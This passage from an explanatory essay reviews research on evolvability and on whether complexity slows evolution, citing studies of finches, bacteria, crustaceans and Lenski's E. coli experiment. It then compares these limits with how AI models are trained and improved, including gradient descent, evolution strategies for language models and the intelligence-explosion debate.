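Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart proposed a route that suits animals better. In *Evolvability* (1998), they point out that animals have diversified enormously while their basic cellular processes have changed little. They attribute this diversification partly to features of those processes that make parts less dependent on one another.

One such feature is weak linkage, in which a signal merely triggers a response that the receiving cell can already carry out. Evolution can then connect the signal to a different response without rebuilding either. Another is exploratory behaviour, in which a process generates many possibilities and keeps those that work. For example, protein fibres inside cells grow and shrink in all directions until local signals stabilise some of them. Blood vessels likewise grow toward tissues that lack oxygen, so a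 mutation that lengthens a leg doesn't require another to extend its blood supply.

Kirschner (2013) argues in *Beyond Darwin* that a larger beak would be very hard for Darwin's finches to evolve if it required separate mutations for the upper half, the lower half, the muscles and the skull. But when Clifford Tabin and colleagues added a growth protein called BMP4 to developing birds, the beaks grew larger and still worked, because the rest of the head adjusted. Such coordinated changes are rare in Fisher's model.

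Kirschner suggests three ways in which selection could have produced such flexibility:

- Animals need to cope with injury, growth and changes in diet during their own lives. Selection for this ability makes development flexible, and evolvability follows as a by-product.
- Flexible development hides the effects of many gene variants, which can then accumulate. In the 1950s Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly eggs to ether, which caused some of the flies to develop a second pair of wings, and bred from the flies that responded. Eventually the extra wings appeared without ether.
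- After a mass extinction, or on an empty island, the ability to vary may matter more than the ability to compete. Today's animals may descend from unusually variable survivors.

Selection for flexibility within an animal's lifetime is the most plausible of these explanations, because it needs no foresight and works with or without sex. However, evolvability would then be a by-product. Selection favours evolvability itself only in the argument about extinctions, which is the hardest to test.

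Robustness to mutation is harder to select for than robustness to injury or stress. According to Wagner, such selection works only if the population size multiplied by the rate of neutral mutations exceeds one, so that many members carry different neutral mutations. For a gene of 1,000 bases in a population of a million viruses that miscopy one site in 100,000, the product could be as high as 10,000. For a gene of the same length in humans, with an effective population size of 10,000, it is about 0.1 even if every mutation is neutral.

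### Learning from past environments

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) compare the evolution of evolvability to learning. A learner improves through small corrections based on past experience, yet can respond well to new situations. They argue that evolution can do the same, because selection shapes how organisms vary as well as which traits they have.

Suppose changing conditions repeatedly favour longer front and back legs together, or shorter ones together. A mutation that makes one gene regulate the length of both pairs can help immediately if it brings both closer to their best length. The link remains when conditions change, so later mutations tend to alter both pairs together. The link therefore reflects the population's past environments, and each step in its evolution was useful when it happened.

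Learning can also fail by overfitting, which means memorising particular cases instead of the pattern behind them. *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) showed in simulations that remedies for overfitting also promote evolvability. These remedies include varied or noisy experience and a preference for simple solutions. In organisms, that preference could arise if each connection between genes reduced fitness. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, illustrates the difference between memorising and generalising by comparing a nervous system that recognises only the exact outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognises snakes in general.

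The analogy explains how evolvability could increase without foresight, but it also implies that what a population has learned is useful only if new environments share some structure with old ones.

### Programs that evolved near a boundary

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues tested how different patterns of environmental change affect evolvability. They used self-copying computer programs, each 100 instructions long, in populations of up to 22,500. Two environments each rewarded logic tasks that the other penalised. For about 30,000 generations, the environment stayed the same, alternated between the two every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average, or changed to a random set of rewards about every 30 generations. Each treatment had 20 populations.

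The researchers then made every possible single and double mutant of the most common program in each population, more than three million per program, and counted those perfectly suited to the opposite environment. The median count was about 45,800 when the environment had alternated every 30 generations, about 4,600 when it had changed every 300 generations, 16 when it had changed at random, and at most one when it had stayed constant.

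Evolvability had therefore evolved in a consistent direction, but only when the environment changed predictably and at a suitable rate. Successful lineages stayed close to the boundary between genotypes suited to one environment and those suited to the other. Some closeness would be expected in any population that had recently crossed the boundary, but the pattern strengthened gradually over many changes, which suggests that selection kept favouring lineages that could cross back quickly.

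In other runs, the mutation rate could evolve too. From a starting rate of one error per 1,000 instructions, it barely fell when the environments alternated every 30 generations, but dropped more than a hundredfold in a constant environment. Kumawat and colleagues then moved evolved programs to an environment with 127 new tasks. Programs from the alternating environments evolved to perform a median of about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. When all programs had evolved at the same fixed mutation rate, their past environments made no significant difference to the number of tasks. The higher mutation rate therefore helped programs adapt to an unfamiliar environment, but having many mutants suited to a familiar one did not.

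### Bacteria that had to keep switching

Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), created selection among lineages of bacteria. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can make cellulose, which lets it form a mat on the surface of a liquid, and mutations can turn this ability off or on. Each lineage had six days to produce a mutant that didn't make cellulose, then three days to produce one that did, and the cycle repeated. One mutant of the required type founded the next stage. If a lineage failed to produce one, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. They ran four groups of eight lineages over three years.

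One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, the winning lineages had lost a DNA repair gene, which raised their overall mutation rate 300- to 350-fold. In the fourth, the overall rate stayed normal, but the mutation rate at one place in the genome rose about 10,000-fold.

The mutations occurred in a seven-letter stretch of DNA in a gene that keeps cellulose production off. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the stretch makes them misread everything after it. This disables the gene and turns cellulose production on. Losing the extra copy turns production off again. So does adding two more, because three extra copies make 21 letters, a multiple of three, and the cell reads the rest of the gene correctly. Cells easily miscopy repeated sequences, and each added copy makes the next error more likely. After such changes became common, the share of lineages that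 died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

Before the winning lineage began to expand, the gene had acquired 24 mutations on the way to this genetic switch, each of which had helped the bacteria reach the type required at the time. Some increased the gene's activity, which made the seven-letter stretch more likely to double because cells miscopy heavily used genes more often. Selection among individuals spread these mutations, and selection among lineages favoured those whose mutations had made further switching easier.

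Barnett and colleagues then tested a strain with one extra copy under harsher conditions. They started 32 lineages, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed 24 hours per switch. Every lineage that lost the extra copy in its first switch died out at the next one. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. This is strong evidence that evolvability increased because it was useful, although the original switch evolved in only one group out of four. Fast switching also left more time for other improvements. During the six-day stage, 21% of switches made through the repeated stretch came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of other switches. Some of these mutations raised fitness.

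Bacteria that cause disease face conditions similar to those Barnett and colleagues call "contrived" in their own experiment. Each time the immune system learns to recognise them, they must change or die, and few survive to infect the next host. Many have highly mutable stretches of DNA, called contingency loci, that work like the switch in the experiment. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes that these loci are most common in pathogens.

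The Lyme disease bacterium uses a different mechanism, which changes the protein on its surface by copying pieces of silent DNA into an active gene. A group including Christopher Graves, Dustin Brisson and Sniegowski, who had earlier helped state the foresight objection, found that selection had made the silent pieces more diverse. These pieces make no protein until they are copied, so their diversity is useful only because it varies the surface protein. The announcement *Evolution can select for evolvability* (2013) calls this the first clear evidence that selection has acted on evolvability.

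### Large sexual organisms

These results don't transfer easily to animals and plants. Kumawat and colleagues say that, on the strictest reading, their results may hold only for single-celled asexual organisms with large populations and high mutation rates. The programs they studied also couldn't sense their surroundings, whereas many animals can respond to a familiar change without any mutation. In sexual organisms, recombination soon separates most mutators from the mutations they produce.

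Selection among lineages is also much weaker when the lineages are species, because species usually last for many thousands of generations. A gene variant that increases evolvability but makes its carriers 0.1% less fit falls from half the population to under 1% in 5,000 generations. The extinction of less evolvable species would come too late to save it. Selection among species can therefore increase evolvability only through features that barely reduce individuals' fitness or that also benefit them.

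Sex may be an example. Only about one animal species in 1,000 reproduces entirely without it, and most of those have close sexual relatives, which suggests that asexual lineages arise repeatedly but soon die out. Slow adaptation could explain these extinctions, but so could a build-up of harmful mutations.

For most other features of large organisms, mutations that help immediately are a more likely source of evolvability. Gene duplications are candidates, since extra copies can immediately increase the supply of a useful protein and diverge later. Wagner proposes that researchers look for more such mutations and measure their effects on fitness and evolvability separately. If the most successful of these mutations spread entirely because of their immediate effects, evolvability in animals would be a by-product, though it could still increase as animals became more complex.

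## Has evolution slowed as organisms became more complex?

If complexity makes organisms harder to improve, evolution might have slowed as complex organisms appeared. Fossils don't preserve fitness, so most studies of the historical record start with complexity, measured as the number of kinds of parts, such as types of cell or limb. In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, the biologist Daniel McShea (1996) leaves usefulness out of this count, so by his measure a wrecked car is still complex. He argues that if the count included how well the parts work, biologists couldn't use it to test whether complex organisms are more evolvable, because they would no longer be measuring complexity and evolvability separately.

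### Random spread away from a minimum

The most complex animals today have more cell types than the first animals did. McShea distinguishes two ways this could have happened. In a driven trend, lineages gain complexity more often than they lose it. In a passive trend, gains and losses are equally common, but no lineage can fall below a minimum complexity, so the group can spread only toward greater complexity.

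The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould popularised the passive account with the image of a drunk staggering at random between a wall and a gutter. The drunk always ends up in the gutter, because the wall blocks the other direction. The wall represents the minimum complexity an organism needs to survive, and life began close to that minimum.

Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum complexity. In each period, every lineage is equally likely to gain or lose one kind of part, except that those at the minimum can't lose any. After 100 periods, the average lineage has seven or eight more kinds of part than the minimum, and the most complex has about 33 more. After 400 periods, the figures are about 15 and 67. Random spread grows with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to spread twice as far. In a passive trend, maximum complexity therefore rises more slowly over time even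 if complex organisms are no harder to improve.

One way to test whether a trend toward complexity is driven or passive is to look at the simplest members of a growing group. If they become more complex too, the trend is probably driven, but if they stay the same, it could be either. A better test compares ancestors with their descendants in lineages well above the minimum complexity, where gains should outnumber losses only if the trend is driven. McShea applied this test to backbones, whose vertebrae differ from one another much more in mammals than in most fish. He found no bias toward gains, which suggests a passive trend.

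### Cell types and crustacean limbs

Valentine, Collins and Meyer (1994), in *Morphological complexity increase in metazoans*, counted the types of cell in living animals, from four in the simplest to more than 200 in humans and their relatives. They plotted these counts against the time when each body plan first appeared. The maximum rose more or less steadily, by about one cell type every three million years, but models of random gains and losses fitted to this record implied a faster rise early on. In an abstract, *Early metazoan evolution and the concept of progress*, Valentine estimates that the animals that left the earliest fossil traces, about 580 million years ago, had some 30 cell types. If animals originated 600 million years ago, they gained more than one type per million years at first.

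McShea considers these data too weak to establish the shape of the curve. Biologists have studied human cells far more closely than those of other animals, so they have probably distinguished more types in humans. The counts also come from living species, which may have fewer cell types than their extinct relatives did. The true maximum could have risen sharply early on and hardly changed since. Extrapolating from such records is risky. For example, *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* (2026) treats the growth of complexity over the past four billion years as roughly linear, extends the line backwards, and concludes that life began several billion years before the Earth formed.

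The best evidence for a driven trend comes from crustaceans, the group that includes crabs and shrimps. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much an animal's limbs differ from one another in 66 major groups. They also matched 12 extinct groups from the Palaeozoic, which ended about 250 million years ago, with living relatives. The living group had more specialised limbs in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least 10 of 12 pairs would show an increase only about 2% of the time. New groups also tended to have more kinds of limb than others alive at the time.

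This is evidence that complex crustaceans could become more complex still, but not that they did so as easily as simple ones. An earlier study by John Cisne, which McShea reviews, found that limb specialisation in free-living aquatic arthropods stopped increasing about halfway through the past 540 million years. Extra specialisation may have begun to interfere with how the animals worked. But an animal can't have more kinds of limb than it has pairs of limbs, so the number of kinds may have had little room left to rise. According to *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* (2025), the pace of this specialisation remains poorly known.

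Many lineages have become simpler. Tapeworms have lost their gut and many of their sense organs, vertebrates have lost skull bones, and animals have lost the ability to make many of the amino acids they need. Adamowicz herself warned, in Science 2.0's *Increased complexity*, that the crustacean trend doesn't describe the history of all life, since bacteria remain simple and very successful.

### Complexity that brought no advantage

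Even a driven trend toward complexity need not increase fitness. Lynch and Conery argued in 2003 that genomes grew largely because selection was too weak to prevent it. Extra DNA inside a gene is slightly harmful because it adds places where a mutation can break the gene. If it adds 30 such places, and each mutates once in 100 million generations, the disadvantage is 0.00003%. Selection can remove the extra DNA from a population with an effective size of 100 million, but in one of 10,000, drift determines whether it spreads or disappears. *Organismic complexity is just duct tape*, by Khan, notes that the 1999 model in which harmful mutations preserve duplicate genes already contained the outline of this argument.

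Lynch and Conery found that organisms with larger genomes tend to have smaller effective populations. However, Kenneth Whitney and Theodore Garland reanalysed the data in 2010 and found no significant relationship once they accounted for similarities between related species. The mechanism is plausible, but comparing species across all of life provides few independent cases to test it.

Useless complexity can also arise through constructive neutral evolution, in which parts come to depend on one another without any benefit. The steroid receptors that can no longer separate are a likely example, because the mutations that made them dependent on each other did no harm once the proteins had paired.

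Joseph Thornton and colleagues reconstructed another in 2012. Cells have a molecular pump that contains a ring of six proteins. In most organisms with this pump, the ring has two kinds of protein, but in fungi it has three, because one gene duplicated. The ancestral protein could occupy any of the positions that its two descendants now fill. Each descendant had lost the ability to fit beside certain neighbours, so the fungus needed both, even though the ring had gained no new function.

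McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argued more generally in 2010 that an organism's parts tend to become different from one another unless selection or another constraint keeps them alike. If two pairs of legs start out identical and each changes length at random by about 1% per period, they will typically differ by 1.4% after one period and 14% after 100. In 2013 Leonore Fleming and McShea reported that laboratory mutants of the fruit fly were more complex than normal flies, as this idea predicts. The comparison may overstate the effect, since geneticists are more likely to notice and keep flies that look unusual, but it suggests mutation alone could drive a trend toward complexity.

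In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, Lynch (2025) attacks recent attempts by physicists, chemists and geologists to make rising complexity a law of nature. He argues that there is no evidence that selection relentlessly favours complexity, and much evidence that it does not. For example, the cells of animals, plants and fungi have more complicated machinery for making proteins than bacteria do, but it is no faster or more accurate. He concludes that growth in molecular complexity is confined to a few lineages and results from weak selection. He also lists evolvability among the scientific fads that left little of value, if any.

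Some of the researchers Lynch criticises have a partial defence. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, argue that complexity can increase in general while many simple organisms survive, though this is also true of any passive trend. The biologist Jerry Coyne largely agrees with Lynch, but objects in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025) that most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors, so the lineages involved are not so few. Neither point justifies inferring improvement from complexity. If parts can accumulate through random spread, drift or mutual dependence, the existence of complex animals is weak evidence that they are easy to improve.

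### Twelve populations of bacteria

Fossils give only rough evidence about the speed of evolution, since new body forms could appear more slowly because niches have filled, not because organisms have become more complex. Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* measures the speed of improvement directly. Each of its 12 populations grows in a flask with a little glucose, and every day the researchers move 1% of the liquid to fresh medium, which allows about 6.6 generations of growth. To measure fitness, they revive frozen ancestors, let them compete with their descendants, and divide the descendants' growth rate by the ancestors'.

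The bacteria improved quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With t as the number of generations, they were:

- a curve with an upper limit, fitness = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)
- a power law, which has no limit, fitness = (1 + 0.00515t)<sup>0.095</sup>

| Generation | Fitness on the curve with a limit | Fitness on the power law |
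|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 82,500 | 1.66 | 1.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law fitted better than the curve with a limit. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested both curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions among samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1% on average, compared with the 3.9% predicted by the power law and the 1.3% predicted by the curve with a limit. All nine populations improved, so none was firmly stuck on a local peak after 40,000 generations.

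The power law still describes a severe slowdown. Once the experiment is well under way, the total number of generations must grow about 2.7-fold for each further 10% gain in fitness. The fit also does not prove that fitness has no limit, since a curve with a much higher limit might look the same over 60,000 generations. The result also depends somewhat on the definition of fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that measuring fitness per generation or per day of growth can change the apparent size of a mutation's benefit, and even which of two mutants seems fitter.

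The experiment has continued, and the team froze samples from generation 82,500 in November 2025 (Barrick 2025, *Return of the coli*). At that generation the two curves differ by about 0.11, more than at generation 60,000. But when the team stored the 80,000-generation samples in 2024, it was still an open question which population was fittest (Barrick Lab, *80,000 Generations*).

### Why the gains shrink

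One cause of the slowdown is diminishing returns, meaning that a helpful mutation tends to bring a smaller benefit to a fitter organism. Suppose a bacterium could use ten more units of glucose than it takes in, and two mutations each raise its intake by six. Whichever comes first adds six usable units, and the other then adds only four. Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito (2018) report in *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* that this pattern occurs across different species and conditions, and they also found it in another yeast.

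Wiser and colleagues showed that diminishing returns can produce a power law when combined with clonal interference, the competition among lineages that carry different helpful mutations. The benefit of each successive mutation shrinks but never reaches zero. Their model also predicted faster gains in populations with mutators, and the data confirmed this. Helpful mutations also become rarer. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce and colleagues (2024) inserted DNA into genes throughout the genomes of ancestral and evolved bacteria and found that the number of helpful insertions fell rapidly during the experiment.

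None of this requires the bacteria to have become more complex. By generation 50,000 their genomes were, on average, slightly shorter than the ancestor's. Donofrio, Blasius and colleagues (2026) separate closeness to an optimum from complexity more directly in *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, although they designed their experiment to study antibiotics. They took bacteria from five populations at generation 50,000, along with the original ancestor, and let them evolve for 1,000 generations. Some stayed in the usual medium, where carbon is scarce, and others evolved in one where nitrogen is scarce.

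In the usual medium, the descendants of the evolved bacteria gained only about 3% in fitness, while the ancestor's descendants gained 27%. In the nitrogen-poor medium, the average gain was 56%, although the researchers couldn't measure two of the 12 populations reliably. Gains of that size had taken at least 20,000 generations in the original experiment. The evolved bacteria had the same genes in both media, so their complexity can't explain why they improved slowly in one and quickly in the other. The usual medium doesn't prevent fast improvement either, since the ancestor's descendants gained 27% in it. The evolved bacteria were already much closer to the best state for that medium.

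### Comparing simple and complex lineages

Comparing species does not isolate the effect of complexity, because complex and simple organisms differ in too many other ways, including population size and generation time. At the mutation rates measured in *E. coli*, the population in one of Lenski's flasks, with an effective size of about 30 million, gets roughly 30,000 new mutations per generation. A human population with an effective size of 10,000 and 70 new mutations per child gets about 700,000, more than 20 times as many. But the bacteria go through about 2,400 generations a year, while one human generation takes nearly 30 years, so the bacteria get about 3,000 times as many mutations per year.

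A small population produces fewer mutations, and drift removes more of the slightly helpful ones. But drift also keeps the population further from its optimum, where more mutations help. Sex also affects how fast a population adapts, because recombination can bring together helpful mutations from different individuals, which the bacteria in Lenski's flasks can't do. A mouse could therefore adapt faster or slower than a bacterium for reasons unrelated to its complexity. Studying more species would help only a little, since large bodies with many cell types evolved in just a few lineages, and their living members share many of the same differences from bacteria.

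A fair comparison would need organisms that differ in complexity and little else. In 2023 a team including Roy Moger-Reischer and Jay Lennon came close, using a bacterium with 901 genes and a version that other researchers had reduced to 493. The two had similar mutation rates. Removing the genes had cut fitness by more than half, but the smaller cell regained the lost fitness within 2,000 generations, and its relative fitness rose 39% faster than the larger cell's. A cost of complexity would predict this result, but so would diminishing returns, because the smaller cell started further below the highest fitness it could reach.

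Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by first letting both kinds of cell adapt until their fitness gains slowed to the same rate. They could then give both the same defect, adjusted to lower fitness by the same percentage, and measure how fast each recovered, keeping population sizes equal and preventing gene exchange. If the cell with 901 genes recovered more slowly in repeated trials with different defects, its extra genes would be the most likely cause.

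## Do the biological limits apply to AI systems that are designed and trained?

Species depend on undirected mutations and can't start again with a new design. Neither limit applies to AI systems. Most are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training software calculates which way to change each one. Engineers also plan changes, test them on copies and abandon unpromising designs. Complexity here means the number of parameters in a network or, for a whole system, the number of interdependent parts. AI systems now help to build their successors, and that process should slow down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

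### Writers who argue from evolution

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than people at designing machines would start an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues from the evolution of the human brain that diminishing returns need not prevent one. Our ancestors' brains grew at a steady or slightly increasing pace for millions of years, and he reasons that this growth should have slowed if each improvement had made the next much harder.

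Selection on brains may have strengthened over that time and hidden the falling returns. Yudkowsky replies that a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% benefit takes 875 generations. One with a 0.03% benefit would take 87,500, roughly the interval from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, so he thinks the benefit of each mutation can't have fallen far. But a trait can evolve quickly even if each gene variant has a tiny effect, because selection can slightly shift the frequencies of thousands of variants at once.

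Yudkowsky also argues that engineers should find improvement no harder than evolution did, because they can aim at a distant goal. Freely rotating wheels have evolved only a handful of times because a half-built wheel is useless to an animal, but an engineer can design a whole wheel before making any of it. This argument is stronger than the brain evidence, which shows little about complexity. He describes the human brain as a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, and a larger organ of the same design need not have more kinds of interacting parts.

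Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses animals to make a different argument, that diminishing returns can still produce large effects. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly but is hardly 284 times as clever, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Returns to brain size diminish, yet humans have transformed the planet. Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. A chess program that wins 94% of its games wins about 99.8% of five-game matches. The argument is a good one, but neuron counts are not evidence about how hard each improvement was to find.

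Branwen was answering the technologist Ramez Naam, who expects self-improvement to taper off. Naam argues from computational complexity theory, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is also sceptical, but on economic grounds. Neither relies on Kauffman's or Orr's results, so we have to judge whether those results apply to AI by looking at how AI systems improve.

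### Guessing the way down and calculating it

Training adjusts a network's parameters to try to reduce its error. Suppose the error rises equally steeply in every direction from a single best setting of n parameters. This is Fisher's model, with error to minimize instead of fitness to maximize. A program that makes random changes and keeps those that reduce the error does best with steps about 1.2/√n times the remaining distance to the best setting. Around 27% of its trials then succeed, and the average trial shortens the distance by a fraction of about 0.2/n.

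Halving the distance to the optimum takes about 3.5n trials with n parameters, which is 350 trials for 100 parameters and 24 billion for seven billion. Orr's 1/n factor arises for the same reason, but the organisms in his model also lose most of their helpful mutations to drift, while a program keeps every improvement it finds.

Training software avoids the guessing by calculating the gradient, a list of how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Backpropagation produces the whole list with a few times as much computation as measuring the error once, however many parameters there are. If the error formed a perfectly round bowl, a single step of the right length against the gradient would reach the bottom.

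Real error surfaces are more like long, narrow valleys. Suppose the surface curves 10,000 times as sharply across the valley as along it. A long step would overshoot the valley and climb the opposite side, so the program has to take steps short enough for the sharpest curve. Halving the remaining distance along the valley floor then takes about 7,000 steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can reduce this to a few dozen. Such surfaces, which engineers call poorly conditioned, also slow random search, on top of the slowdown from n.

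Gradient training therefore avoids the part of Orr's cost of complexity that comes from trying random directions, but it still stops at local minima, just as an adaptive walk stops at Kauffman's local peaks.

In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that poor local minima are rare in large networks. A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum only if the error surface curves up in every direction. If each of 100 directions were independently as likely to curve up as down, the chance of all of them curving up would be about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Nearly all such points would be saddle points, where the surface curves down in at least one direction. In small networks trained on images, they found that zero-gradient points with higher error had more downward directions.

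A year later, Anna Choromanska and colleagues used the physics of disordered magnets, which had also inspired Kauffman, to argue that most local minima of large networks are nearly as good as the best one. Their proof relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that different paths through a network switch on and off independently. There is still good reason to expect networks to escape Kauffman's catastrophe. The catastrophe occurs when a single mutation gives most of the contributions to fitness new random values, whereas a small change to one parameter alters a network's output only slightly.

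### Problems that give selection nothing to follow

In 2006, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a theory that lets us compare evolution with other ways of learning. He treats an organism as a rule that gives a response to each set of circumstances, and measures its performance by how well its responses match those of an ideal rule. In each generation, a limited number of mutants face a limited number of circumstances. If any mutants do noticeably better than their parent, one of them founds the next generation. Otherwise, a mutant that does about as well as the parent founds it.

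Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process can get as close as required to any rule in the class within a feasible number of generations. A number is feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs, such as its square or cube. He proved that every evolvable class can also be learned from examples, but that some learnable classes are not evolvable.

His counterexample is a rule that depends on whether an odd number of certain switches are on. Suppose 50 of 100 switches matter and all settings are equally common. An organism that tracks 49 of the right switches responds correctly exactly half the time, no more often than one that ignores them all. Selection therefore can't favor organisms that are closer to the right set, which is one of roughly 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets. A program that can examine individual examples can treat each one as an equation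 and usually find the right set by algebra from a little over 100 examples.

Evolution is therefore a relatively weak way to learn, because it uses only overall scores. Gradient training does little better on this problem, since nearly every small change looks equally useless when the program averages over many examples. Gradients speed up learning when gradual improvement is possible, but otherwise an AI system needs another method, such as algebra or deliberate design.

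### Improving a model with worse copies

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them on particular tasks, usually with gradients. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used random changes instead, on models with up to eight billion parameters. In each round, the researchers made 30 altered versions of a model by adding small random numbers to all its parameters. They scored each version on a task, then changed the original by a weighted average of the 30 random changes, with positive weights for versions that scored above average and negative weights for the others. Earlier experiments had used 10,000 versions or more for much smaller networks.

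On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, this method beat reinforcement learning, a gradient-based approach that rewards good answers, for all seven models tested. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the two approaches again on four tasks, and gradients won in seven of eight cases. The two teams' results for Countdown differ most in how well the gradient-based method did:

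| Model | Random changes, Qiu and colleagues | Gradients, Qiu and colleagues | Random changes, Abdi and colleagues | Gradients, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Which method does better may therefore depend largely on how well each team set up its gradient-based training. But both teams found that random changes to more than a billion parameters can greatly improve a model. This would be impossible in so few rounds if the error surface were a perfect bowl.

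Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that a weighted average of random changes can improve a model even when every altered version is worse than the original. Partway through training, almost none of the 30 versions beat the model they came from, yet averaging their changes kept improving it. Random changes to billions of parameters are nearly equal in size and do similar amounts of damage, so the remaining differences in score show which changes also contained something useful. Averaging preserves the useful part, while the rest partly cancels out.

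Two further tests support this explanation. With smaller random changes, some versions beat the original, but training made less progress because the differences between versions were too small to distinguish from noise in the scores. Moving the model a short way toward the best version alone improved it, but less than averaging did. Natural selection can't use averaging, because no organism inherits a weighted average of its relatives' mutations with the harmful ones reversed.

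For a model with seven billion parameters, Dailey and colleagues calculate that each round moves the model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every useful unit. In a bowl with seven billion equally steep directions, halving the distance to the bottom by this method would take about 300 million rounds, even with the best step size, but their experiments on language models took only 500 rounds. Most directions around a pretrained model must therefore be almost flat for any one task. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) had similarly found that fine-tuning can work as well in a small number of dimensions as in the full parameter space. Like Martin and Lenormand's organisms, these models behave as if they had far fewer dimensions than a simple count would give.

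Some researchers doubt that so few versions can be enough. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct search is ineffective and unstable because a random direction among billions is almost at right angles to any useful one. It proposes searching a much smaller space instead. The geometry is correct, but the ratio of 15,000 to one already accounts for it, and the models still improved.

The number of versions needed also depends on the scoring. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) shows that the scoring method causes some of the failures with only two versions. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, two versions often get the same total, and the model learns nothing from that round. If the totals differ, the usual rescaling turns them into +1 and −1 however small the difference is, so a lucky answer changes the model as much as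 a real improvement does.

### Are larger models easier to improve by chance?

If most directions are nearly flat and enough of the others lead to improvement, a single random change might help. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested this on models from one family with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of random changes that improved a model's score rose steadily with its size. They used the same typical change per parameter in every model, so the total change was about eight times as long in the largest model as in the smallest. In Fisher's model with equally important traits, changes scaled this way would help larger models much less often.

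A small experiment suggests that varied training is part of the cause. Gan and Isola trained networks to continue curves and then tested them on a straight line. Random changes to an untrained network had almost no effect on its predictions. In a network trained on waves, lines and several other shapes, they produced many different continuations, some of which fitted the line well. A network trained only on lines was already nearly perfect, so random changes couldn't improve it.

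Gan and Isola compare this to the Baldwin effect, in which evolution favours genotypes that make useful behaviour easy to learn within a lifetime. The result also fits Watson and Szathmáry's argument that varied past environments can shape the variation available for later adaptation.

Gan and Isola made thousands of randomly changed copies of a model, kept the 50 best and combined their answers by vote. For the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat standard methods, although each answer takes more computation with 50 copies. A model with three billion parameters scored 86.7% on a test of school mathematics. Nineteen percentage points of that came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. The method barely helped the smallest models and failed without pretraining, and the gains levelled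 off in the largest models and once many copies had been tried.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, repeated the search with 300 random changes to each of 18 models. In 12 models, they found changes that still helped on new mathematics problems. They think fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. To test this, they added a set of numbers to each layer's internal signals, the same for every question. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a standard fine-tuning method that can respond differently to each question.

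Saved versions of one model showed when those abilities had formed. After the model had been pretrained on nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the fixed numbers already helped it sort texts into categories. But on science questions and other harder tasks, even the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had been pretrained on about 100 billion tokens.

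Within this range, larger models are easier to improve by chance, the opposite of what Orr's model predicts when every trait matters equally. But the improvements mostly draw on abilities the models already gained in pretraining, so they aren't evidence that entirely new abilities become easier to create. Larger models in a family also tend to have more copies of the same kinds of part, so comparing them doesn't test whether adding new kinds of part makes a system harder to improve.

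### New skills at the expense of old ones

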